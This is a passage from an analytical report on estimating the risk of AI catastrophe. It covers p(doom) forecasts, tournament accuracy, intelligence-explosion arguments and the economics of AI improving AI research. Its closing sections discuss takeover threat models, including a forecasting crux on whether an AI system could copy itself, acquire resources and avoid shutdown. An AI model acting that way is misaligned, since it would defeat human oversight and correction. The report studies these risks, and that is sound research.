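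No single outcome can refute a 10% chance of rain tomorrow either, so the problem applies to all probabilities for single events. Meteorologists get around it by making thousands of forecasts, which brings the argument back to the problem of scoring. Khlaaf's demand is more useful when applied to the steps that lead to a disaster. When Elon Musk promises that people will be on Mars in five to seven years, reporters can ask whether SpaceX has a working vehicle or a lander for the journey. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, wants the same kind of check on claims about AI. He would tolerate what he calls "handwaving" in casual conversation, but he thinks legislation needs a chain of physical, measurable evidence.

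Nate Soares, quoted in the same article, considers such details irrelevant because a machine that improved itself would find methods nobody has imagined. He may be right, but his argument leaves out most of the steps that outsiders could have checked, so they have little to rely on except his confidence.

### What the numbers may crowd out

In a column for the Financial Times in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford asked whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures starts serious conversations about AI or helps people avoid them. He notes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. He retells a story from Véliz's book about a court astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, the astrologer tried to save himself by answering that he would die three days before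 the king.

Even an honest, accurate estimate can leave out what people need to know to decide what to do. Harford cites the planning expert Kees van der Heijden, who met strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but had not thought hard about whether it would come from mainframes, laptops or games consoles. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still made the wrong products. Similarly, a minister who learned that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 4% would not know whether to guard laboratories, data centres or elections.

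Prospect's essay is more concerned with whose numbers get heard. The essay finds it odd that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, set off the alarm of September 2026. In it, the linguist Emily Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters believe people inside the industry and classify critics as sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules designed around a fantasy of the future will leave today's technology, and the companies behind it, ungoverned.

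Engineers at Anthropic know things about AI systems that outsiders don't, so their views deserve attention. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how hard it is to grow a pathogen, how armies guard their missiles and how governments behave in an emergency. Very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons, according to Herbert Lin, who works on nuclear risk at Stanford and is quoted in the CNN report that Scripps News republished. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Readers can't tell from an engineer's single percentage which of these matters she understands and which she has guessed.

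### What the critics' own advice assumes

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development. Their opponents answer that this advice needs a probability too. Let *C* be the cost of a rule, *H* the harm from a catastrophe, and *r* the fraction of the risk that the rule would remove. If costs and benefits are all that count, the rule is worth having when the chance of catastrophe *p* satisfies

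*p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*)

Suppose a rule would cause 50,000 deaths by delaying new medicines, but would also cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by a tenth. On average, the rule would prevent more deaths than it causes if that risk is above 0.05% (50,000 divided by 100 million, which is a tenth of a billion). Anyone who accepts these figures and opposes the rule in order to save lives is acting as if the risk were below 0.05%, even if she has never given a number.

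She could instead dispute *r*, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They believe that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know that if the subject is as uncertain as they claim. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how much the risk would rise. That is a fair question, but they don't need a full answer to it. A householder can know that an unlocked door makes burglary more likely without knowing the chance of a burglary. But they still need a reason to be confident that restrictions would raise the risk rather than lower it, and the commenter's question challenges them to give one.

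Their later paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, contains a similar tension. They write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but also that they are describing what they see as the median outcome, which is the point with half the probability on each side.

The Metaculus reply also argues that numbers expose disagreement, since "negligible" and "not urgent" can mean anything from one in a million to several percent. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. If an AI-assisted cyberattack then shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, while the worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, would barely change theirs.

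The sceptic's figures contradict one another. If she sees a 1% chance of an attack after which she would put the risk at one in a thousand, her estimate today should be at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times what she claimed. The author seems not to have noticed, but the slip supports the case for numbers better than the intended lesson does. Had the sceptic said only that she was "not very worried" now and would be "more worried" after an attack, nobody could have caught the inconsistency. Consistent guesses can still be wrong, of course.

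Numbers also let people see how opinion changes. In December 2021 the median forecast on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine within about a year. The forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, while one news headline that week was that no invasion would happen. This is good evidence that forecasts of war are useful, but little evidence that forecasts of extinction are, because wars are common enough for forecasters to learn from and this question had an answer within weeks.

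### Borrowing frequencies from other events

An imperfect reference class may still be a better starting point than none. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of candidate reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that surpasses people in general ability. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined the classes. He also estimated that such AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources.

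How he got there shows how much judgement goes into a borrowed frequency. One of his classes is inventions that people once feared might end the world. None has done so, but a record of zero doesn't prove that the chance is zero, so he uses a standard correction that acts as though half an extinction had already occurred. After *n* frightening inventions and no extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

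0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The estimate is 5% if a historian counts nine such inventions and 0.5% if she counts 99. The historical record doesn't show which inventions belong on the list, and nobody would have survived an extinction to record it.

Another class covers what happens to existing species when a far more intelligent one appears. Its main example is the large animals that died out after humans arrived. The ordinary weighted average of his figures for this class is 6.7%, while a geometric average, which is less affected by very high values, is 0.5%. For known threats such as asteroids and exploding stars, the average is about 0.005%.

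Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows what a person has to believe to hold a given view. Someone who expects AI to be very dangerous is relying on comparisons like the extinction of mammoths, while someone who expects it to be safe is relying on comparisons like asteroids and exploding stars. He calls his work rough and invites readers to adjust it. A range from one in 10,000 to one in six supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no figure here is solid enough to justify a law. But it also gives newcomers a reason to justify estimates far outside it, such as "one in a billion" or "99%".

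Smaller disasters offer more data. Tetlock now helps run the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. Harford sees an advantage in this, because people can observe the smaller losses and might learn from them about the larger ones. Scoring forecasts of the smaller losses would at least show which forecasters understand how AI goes wrong.

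Researchers probably can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from the frequency of smaller incidents, as astronomers do with meteorites. Freitas-Groff tried to use the frequency of serious AI incidents to estimate the chance that one kills eight billion people, and described the result as tenuous and a poor fit. A machine seizing power would involve a different process from a medical program malfunctioning. People also change their behaviour after an accident, which may prevent a larger one, whereas a small meteorite strike doesn't make a large one less likely.

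### The 2025 check of the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
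| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect rapid improvement in language models. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 65. Treated as a single observation with the average probabilities, they give a ratio of about 2.5. The right figure is somewhere in between.

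Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too hopeful about green technology, and the experts did worse on it. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from their own technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of AI researchers, and the optimists about AI happened to be right.

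The check also counts against their claim that if anyone's estimates of extinction deserve attention, the trained forecasters' do, since they outperform specialists. In this tournament the forecasters did not outperform the specialists, and neither group's typical member beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. The correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

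A superforecaster who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated the risk of extinction, but there is a limit to how much correcting the first error should raise her estimate. That estimate is the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose she gave the median of 0.38% and had put the chance of such AI at 50%. If she now considers it certain, her estimate doubles to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. Faster progress could close the whole gap only if she had originally thought such AI less than about 13% likely. The rest of the disagreement must concern what the machines would do and whether people could stop them, and maths olympiad results are not evidence about either. Early arrival could also leave less time to prepare, which would be a reason to raise the second probability.

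More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Planning without a p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve forecasting for milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on employment, where a track record can be informative. They admit that a question precise enough to score may be too narrow to matter. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy. They would rather measure how using AI changes people's work.

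For catastrophes they recommend resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever causes it. Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, uses pandemics as the main example. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Since 2009 at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, and governments have never carried out most of them. Such defences would be worth the money even if AI never harmed anyone. The example also gives reason to doubt that better estimates would lead to action, because governments had good estimates for pandemics and still did little.

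Resilience, like most of RAND's recommendations, would do little against an AI system that gained power without an attack. The commenter who challenged Narayanan and Kapoor asked for policies that help on balance whether the risk is high or negligible. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* likewise rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining each proposed route to disaster and the assumptions behind it. Its two authors learned this from years of arguing about environmental apocalypse, and they expect most of the new dangers to look a lot like old ones. In scenario planning, Van der Heijden's method, planners describe several futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. This can show that a plan fails in every future, without using any probabilities. But if one plan fails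 only when AI seizes power and another only when AI turns out to be ordinary software, the planner can't choose between them without some view of which outcome is more likely.

She may not need a precise number. A doctoral researcher who builds models of AI risk suggested, in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, that people should first work out the probability at which a decision would change. In the example of the delayed medicines, that threshold was 0.05% for a catastrophe that kills a billion people. The tournament's median superforecaster gave a comparable catastrophe about 2%, and the median AI expert gave it 12%. Both estimates are above the threshold and would support the rule. To reject the rule on numerical grounds, a critic would have to show that the superforecasters' estimate was 40 times too high.

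## Evidence on whether AI could set off runaway progress

The faster AI improves, the less time governments would have to act on such a threshold, and Good's intelligence explosion would leave them the least. For decades people could argue about such an explosion only from first principles. Now AI companies use AI in their own research, and economists have begun to estimate how much each improvement helps produce the next.

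### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
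3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each step assumes that nothing such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research stops the builders. "Soon" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

For the first step, he points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it too. The second step depends on *extendible methods*, which are easily improved ways of making intelligent systems. Programming is one, since programmers have improved almost every program they ever wrote. Having children doesn't qualify, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them.

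The third step is Good's feedback loop. It needs what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th improvement takes the machines past 100 times their starting level. But suppose the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and go on halving. The total is then

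1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The machines would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% beyond where they started. Chalmers gives these shrinking gains as an example of how the thesis might fail. His evidence for the thesis is thin: he mentions that a fairly small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

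He also answers people who, like Pinker, deny that intelligence is a single quantity. He says the argument needs only some ability that machines can use to make themselves better at it, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about, such as science or weapons design. The link is a further assumption, because a machine could become an excellent programmer and remain a poor judge of people.

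Machines might also get faster without getting cleverer. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once machines are the designers, the first doubling takes two years and the next takes one, because the designers now run twice as fast. The next doublings take six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would end the process before speeds became infinite, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

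### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes only the claim that runaway growth would follow. He considers that claim extraordinary because the growth would have to continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude, and many fast-growing quantities level off long before that. For example, in 1960 researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

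Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The careless fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, although their research became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

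Bottlenecks would also slow the self-improvement loop, just as slow trials would limit how much a researcher who could think instantly could speed up drug research. Building a chip factory takes years and billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

His last objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the inputs that produce it. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

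This objection depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, similarly concedes that his argument will work on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. To settle the matter, someone has to measure how much a machine improves the research, whatever the machine's score.

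Thorstad's reply to the Turing example is more convincing. Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. It is also unclear that the gap between Turing and his contemporaries was small, since many of them may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

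### One formula for both sides

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, engineers need half as much computing power for the same result. Economists describe research with two further numbers. The return to research effort, λ, measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. With λ at 1, twice the effort brings twice the discoveries, while a lower value means that some of the effort goes to waste, for example because two teams do the same work. The other number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. If AI does all the research, and the amount of research it does rises in step with *A*, then

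growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Chalmers's better researchers enter through λ and Thorstad's emptying pond through β. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is larger, each takes more. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year:

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% less time | about 7% more time |
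| First two doublings | 1.93 years | 2.07 years |
| First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Endless doublings | about 15 years | no limit |

A modest change in λ turns a process that fizzles out into one that in theory reaches infinity within fifteen years. But the two paths are less than two months apart after two doublings, so nobody could tell from ordinary progress data which one the industry was on.

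The explosive path is also slower than "explosive" suggests. Software would have to become about 70 billion times as efficient before its efficiency doubled in less than a month, and it would probably reach some limit first. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ at 1 and β still at 0.5, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3.4 years.

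The formula also shows that harder ideas are not enough to refute Chalmers. Take Thorstad's own example of computer chips. To offset the fall in productivity, companies needed about eighteen times the research effort, but over the same 43 years the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly three-million-fold. When progress is steady, λ/β is the growth of the technology divided by the growth of the effort, both on a logarithmic scale:

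ln(3,000,000) / ln(18) ≈ 5.2

So if research effort had grown as fast as chips improved, progress would have accelerated dramatically. It didn't, because putting a million times as many transistors on a chip doesn't add the work of a million chip designers. Thorstad can still object that the formula assumes better software brings proportionately more research, which is the part people know least about. That is a good objection, but it is different from the argument that good ideas get harder to find.

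In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord adds a condition that isn't visible in the formula. Growth can head for infinity by a fixed date only if the *generation time*, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If a new system always takes at least a month to train and test, there can be at most twelve generations a year. Ord also describes forms of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. His result counts against a literal mathematical singularity. It is less reassuring about a period of progress too fast for people to follow, since twelve large advances a year might be enough for that.

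### What could stop the curve

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) ask whether AI progress could become *self-sustaining*, meaning it would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They list what might weaken the loop and find that automating all AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining progress. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left out the possibility that the gains shrink with each round of improvement.

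An AI system that thinks of a better training method still has to test it, and experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, while the other 90% went into experiments. A million automated researchers would get little done while waiting for the same chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the wait might shorten as software improved. It concludes that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments have so far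 been inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need more hardware to be fully effective. One study found that they made the initial training of small models only 1.5 times as efficient each year, but made training the largest models 2.5 times as efficient. In the extreme case, a new algorithm would not help a company until it had enough chips to use it, and the loop would stall until more chips arrived. But engineers may have found algorithms that suit huge models only because they were building huge models.

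Some progress that seems to come from cleverer software really comes from better data. Good data may run short, although AI systems could help make more of it. Research might also still need people for what scientists call taste, which is knowing what is worth trying.

If AI improves only some parts of training, progress could surge and then slow. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. Training as a whole becomes about twice as efficient, then stops improving unless AI also learns to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts. They also think a loop of AI improving AI could run away in "narrow" abilities, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while abilities that are harder to check improve at the old pace.

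Money can loosen some of these limits, because a better model earns more and its owner can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combined this economic loop with the technological one in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they automated all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this if automation advanced fast enough. The six years start from full automation of software research, which no company has announced. Basil Halperin also co-wrote the more cautious paper with Cunningham, and the two results are compatible.

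Politics could intervene as well. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How strong the loop is

To measure the loop, Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption that research rises in step with software by two quantities that someone could in principle measure:

loop strength = λ/β × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency)

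Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. They set λ/β to 1 because estimates suggest that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing power have also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With λ/β at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the research effort, or add roughly 15% more research per point.

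Has each point brought that much? Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4

or 9% a point. At 15% a point the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

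The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, respondents put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. Even a doubling over 16 points comes to only about 4% a point. Research also speeds up by less than staff productivity does, since it needs chips too.

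But the loop depends on how much the latest point adds, which an average can conceal. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of them would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the gain had been twofold, each would have added 9%. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has probably been rising, so the average is a poor guide to the next model.

The result is just as sensitive to λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table shows what each would imply if research inputs tripled every year.

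| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | λ/β | Extra research needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

The loop would already be strong enough on the highest estimate, because 9% is more than 7%. But that estimate dates from 2026, and research inputs may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If all inputs grew tenfold in a year, λ/β would be back at 1.

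The calculation therefore gives some reason to doubt that a runaway loop had begun by September 2026, but hardly any reason to doubt that one could begin in the next few years. Two of its authors largely agree in a note for METR (2026). They call the calibration very loose, list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, and find none of the evidence for those reasons overwhelming. They write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities" and, unlike many who make such statements, give a number that could change their minds.

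### What AI contributes to AI research

AI has helped improve AI for about a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions a system from 2016 that found better ways to train neural networks and one from 2022 that found a faster way to multiply matrices, the main calculation inside them. These were isolated successes, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a broader change, from staff copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to agents writing and editing whole files.

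Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a bad measure of research, because an agent can write a long program where a short one would do. Anthropic also made a more informative comparison, between Claude's judgement and that of human researchers on decisions about AI research. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If this result holds outside Anthropic, judgement may be less of a bottleneck than many researchers assume. Other results are mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a program, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

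Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart of what OpenAI's median researcher spends on AI each day. The figure rose from close to zero in February to about $600 in late August, equivalent to $150,000 over 250 working days. He guesses that the steep rise after late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The company evidently thinks the help is worth paying for. However, the chart measures spending rather than research progress, and a laboratory that has run out of easy ideas would also spend more.

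METR has tested the output more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. Each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from a recent record, and they made only small contributions.

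The contest was hard for the models because people had already found the obvious improvements. But a runaway loop would depend on finding the less obvious ones, since it has to keep going after the easy gains are gone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. A robot that can reach only the low branches gives the farmer a sudden surplus, but he then has to pick the higher apples himself. It is still unclear how quickly AI agents are becoming able to make the harder improvements. METR published its test in July, so it does not cover models released since.

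People close to the work draw very different conclusions. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he reluctantly thinks, based on public evidence, that there is at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He is forecasting automation, which runaway progress requires, but not runaway progress itself. A reader who accepts his 60%, and gives a one in three chance that the loop of AI building better AI would then sustain itself, should put the chance of both at 20%.

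Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, by contrast, calls it "very unlikely" that stronger models will take AI research from twice its normal speed to a hundred times within a few years. Bottlenecks support this view, because research could go a hundred times as fast only if no more than 1% of the work stayed at its old pace, and the work includes training new models. A speed-up of five or ten times is much easier to imagine and would still compress years of progress into months.

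Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) treats two job changes as evidence. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company that aims eventually to automate machine-learning research. Demis Hassabis, who says that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity", gave up daily control of Google DeepMind to concentrate on the future of AGI. Both men know the technology well and, judging by their decisions, expect extensive automation. But they would probably have made the same decisions if they expected only a very profitable tool, so the job changes are weak evidence that AI will set off runaway progress.

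### Nordhaus's tests and the economy since

The Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus examined what national statistics would show if a Singularity were approaching, in a paper he circulated from 2015. He defined a Singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, growth takes off when computers and software can easily replace workers. Information technology then makes up more and more of the economy, and it improves quickly and helps to produce more of itself.

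If that were happening, productivity growth should be speeding up, but it had slowed since peaking in the middle of the twentieth century. Capital should also be growing faster than output, and it was not. Two of his six tests were mildly positive. Capital owners were receiving a growing share of national income, and information technology was becoming a larger part of all capital. But *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, points out that both trends would need about a century to reach the levels his model requires.

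Later figures do not show a take-off either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, far below 20% a year. Official statistics may miss some of the benefit, because people would want far more money to give up their chatbots than they pay for them, and national income does not include that difference.

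Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that an economic Singularity has not begun, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years. One participant in the forum discussion objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly recent data and a model with strong assumptions. The tests would also detect a runaway loop late, as would any forecaster who waits for productivity statistics. If AI systems began to improve their own software rapidly, the first effects would appear inside a few companies, while hospitals, building sites and tax offices might carry on as before for years.

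### What would raise or lower the estimate

Companies have been putting more money, people and chips into AI each year, so fast progress is not in itself a sign of a runaway loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With increases like that, benchmark scores would rise even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement. So would METR's *time horizon*, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in human working hours. If it rises faster, the cause might be a feedback loop or a larger budget.

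The most useful observation would separate AI's contribution to software progress from that of growing computing power and staff. If a shortage of electricity or investors stopped that growth for a year, and software efficiency still improved faster than before, AI would be the obvious candidate to explain the speedup. The table gives invented but reasonable probabilities for this and three other observations, and shows how each would change an initial 10% credence that the loop is about to become self-sustaining.

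| Observation | Chance if it is | Chance if it is not | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress speeds up while staff and computing power stay flat | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Under the same conditions it does not speed up | 30% | 90% | 4% |
| In a controlled trial, one more index point adds over 15% to research output | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Companies spend more on AI agents for their researchers | 90% | 70% | 13% |

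Although spending on AI makes the news most often, it should change the estimate least. A large company could fairly easily run the controlled trial by randomly giving similar research teams an older or a newer model, letting them work for several months and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders could use those figures to replace most of the guesses in the calculation.

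Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun can also provide evidence. The estimated likelihood of runaway progress should rise if AI agents start finding improvements more cheaply than people do and keep finding them as the record gets harder to beat, and fall if each new model has a burst of success and then gets stuck.

The likelihood of a Singularity also depends on which abilities start improving faster. A feedback loop confined to software and mathematics would be a limited intelligence explosion, and most people could still follow what was happening around them. The estimated likelihood of a Singularity should rise much more if AI systems began to learn unfamiliar work from a few examples, because faster progress could then spread to tasks that computers can't grade.

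## What evidence would change estimates of a takeover

People who agree about how fast AI is progressing can still disagree about whether people can control it, so learning the pace changes estimates of a takeover less than one might expect. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI and asked them which observations would change their minds.

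### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were subject experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all subject experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on AI risk. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

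The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics, which was that politicians and the public had started taking an interest in AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

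For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years, so a takeover that left billions of people alive and working would not count. In answer to a question closer to takeover, participants named the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Some participants might welcome such a change, so these are not quite takeover dates.

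The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of the kinds of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. They disagreed mainly about how soon machines would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

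### Why near-term evidence closes so little of the gap

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate on a larger question. The participants looked for cruxes that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

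A large number was never likely. By Carlsmith's reasoning about predictable changes of mind, a forecaster's estimate today should already allow for what she expects to learn. If two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average. The institute points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

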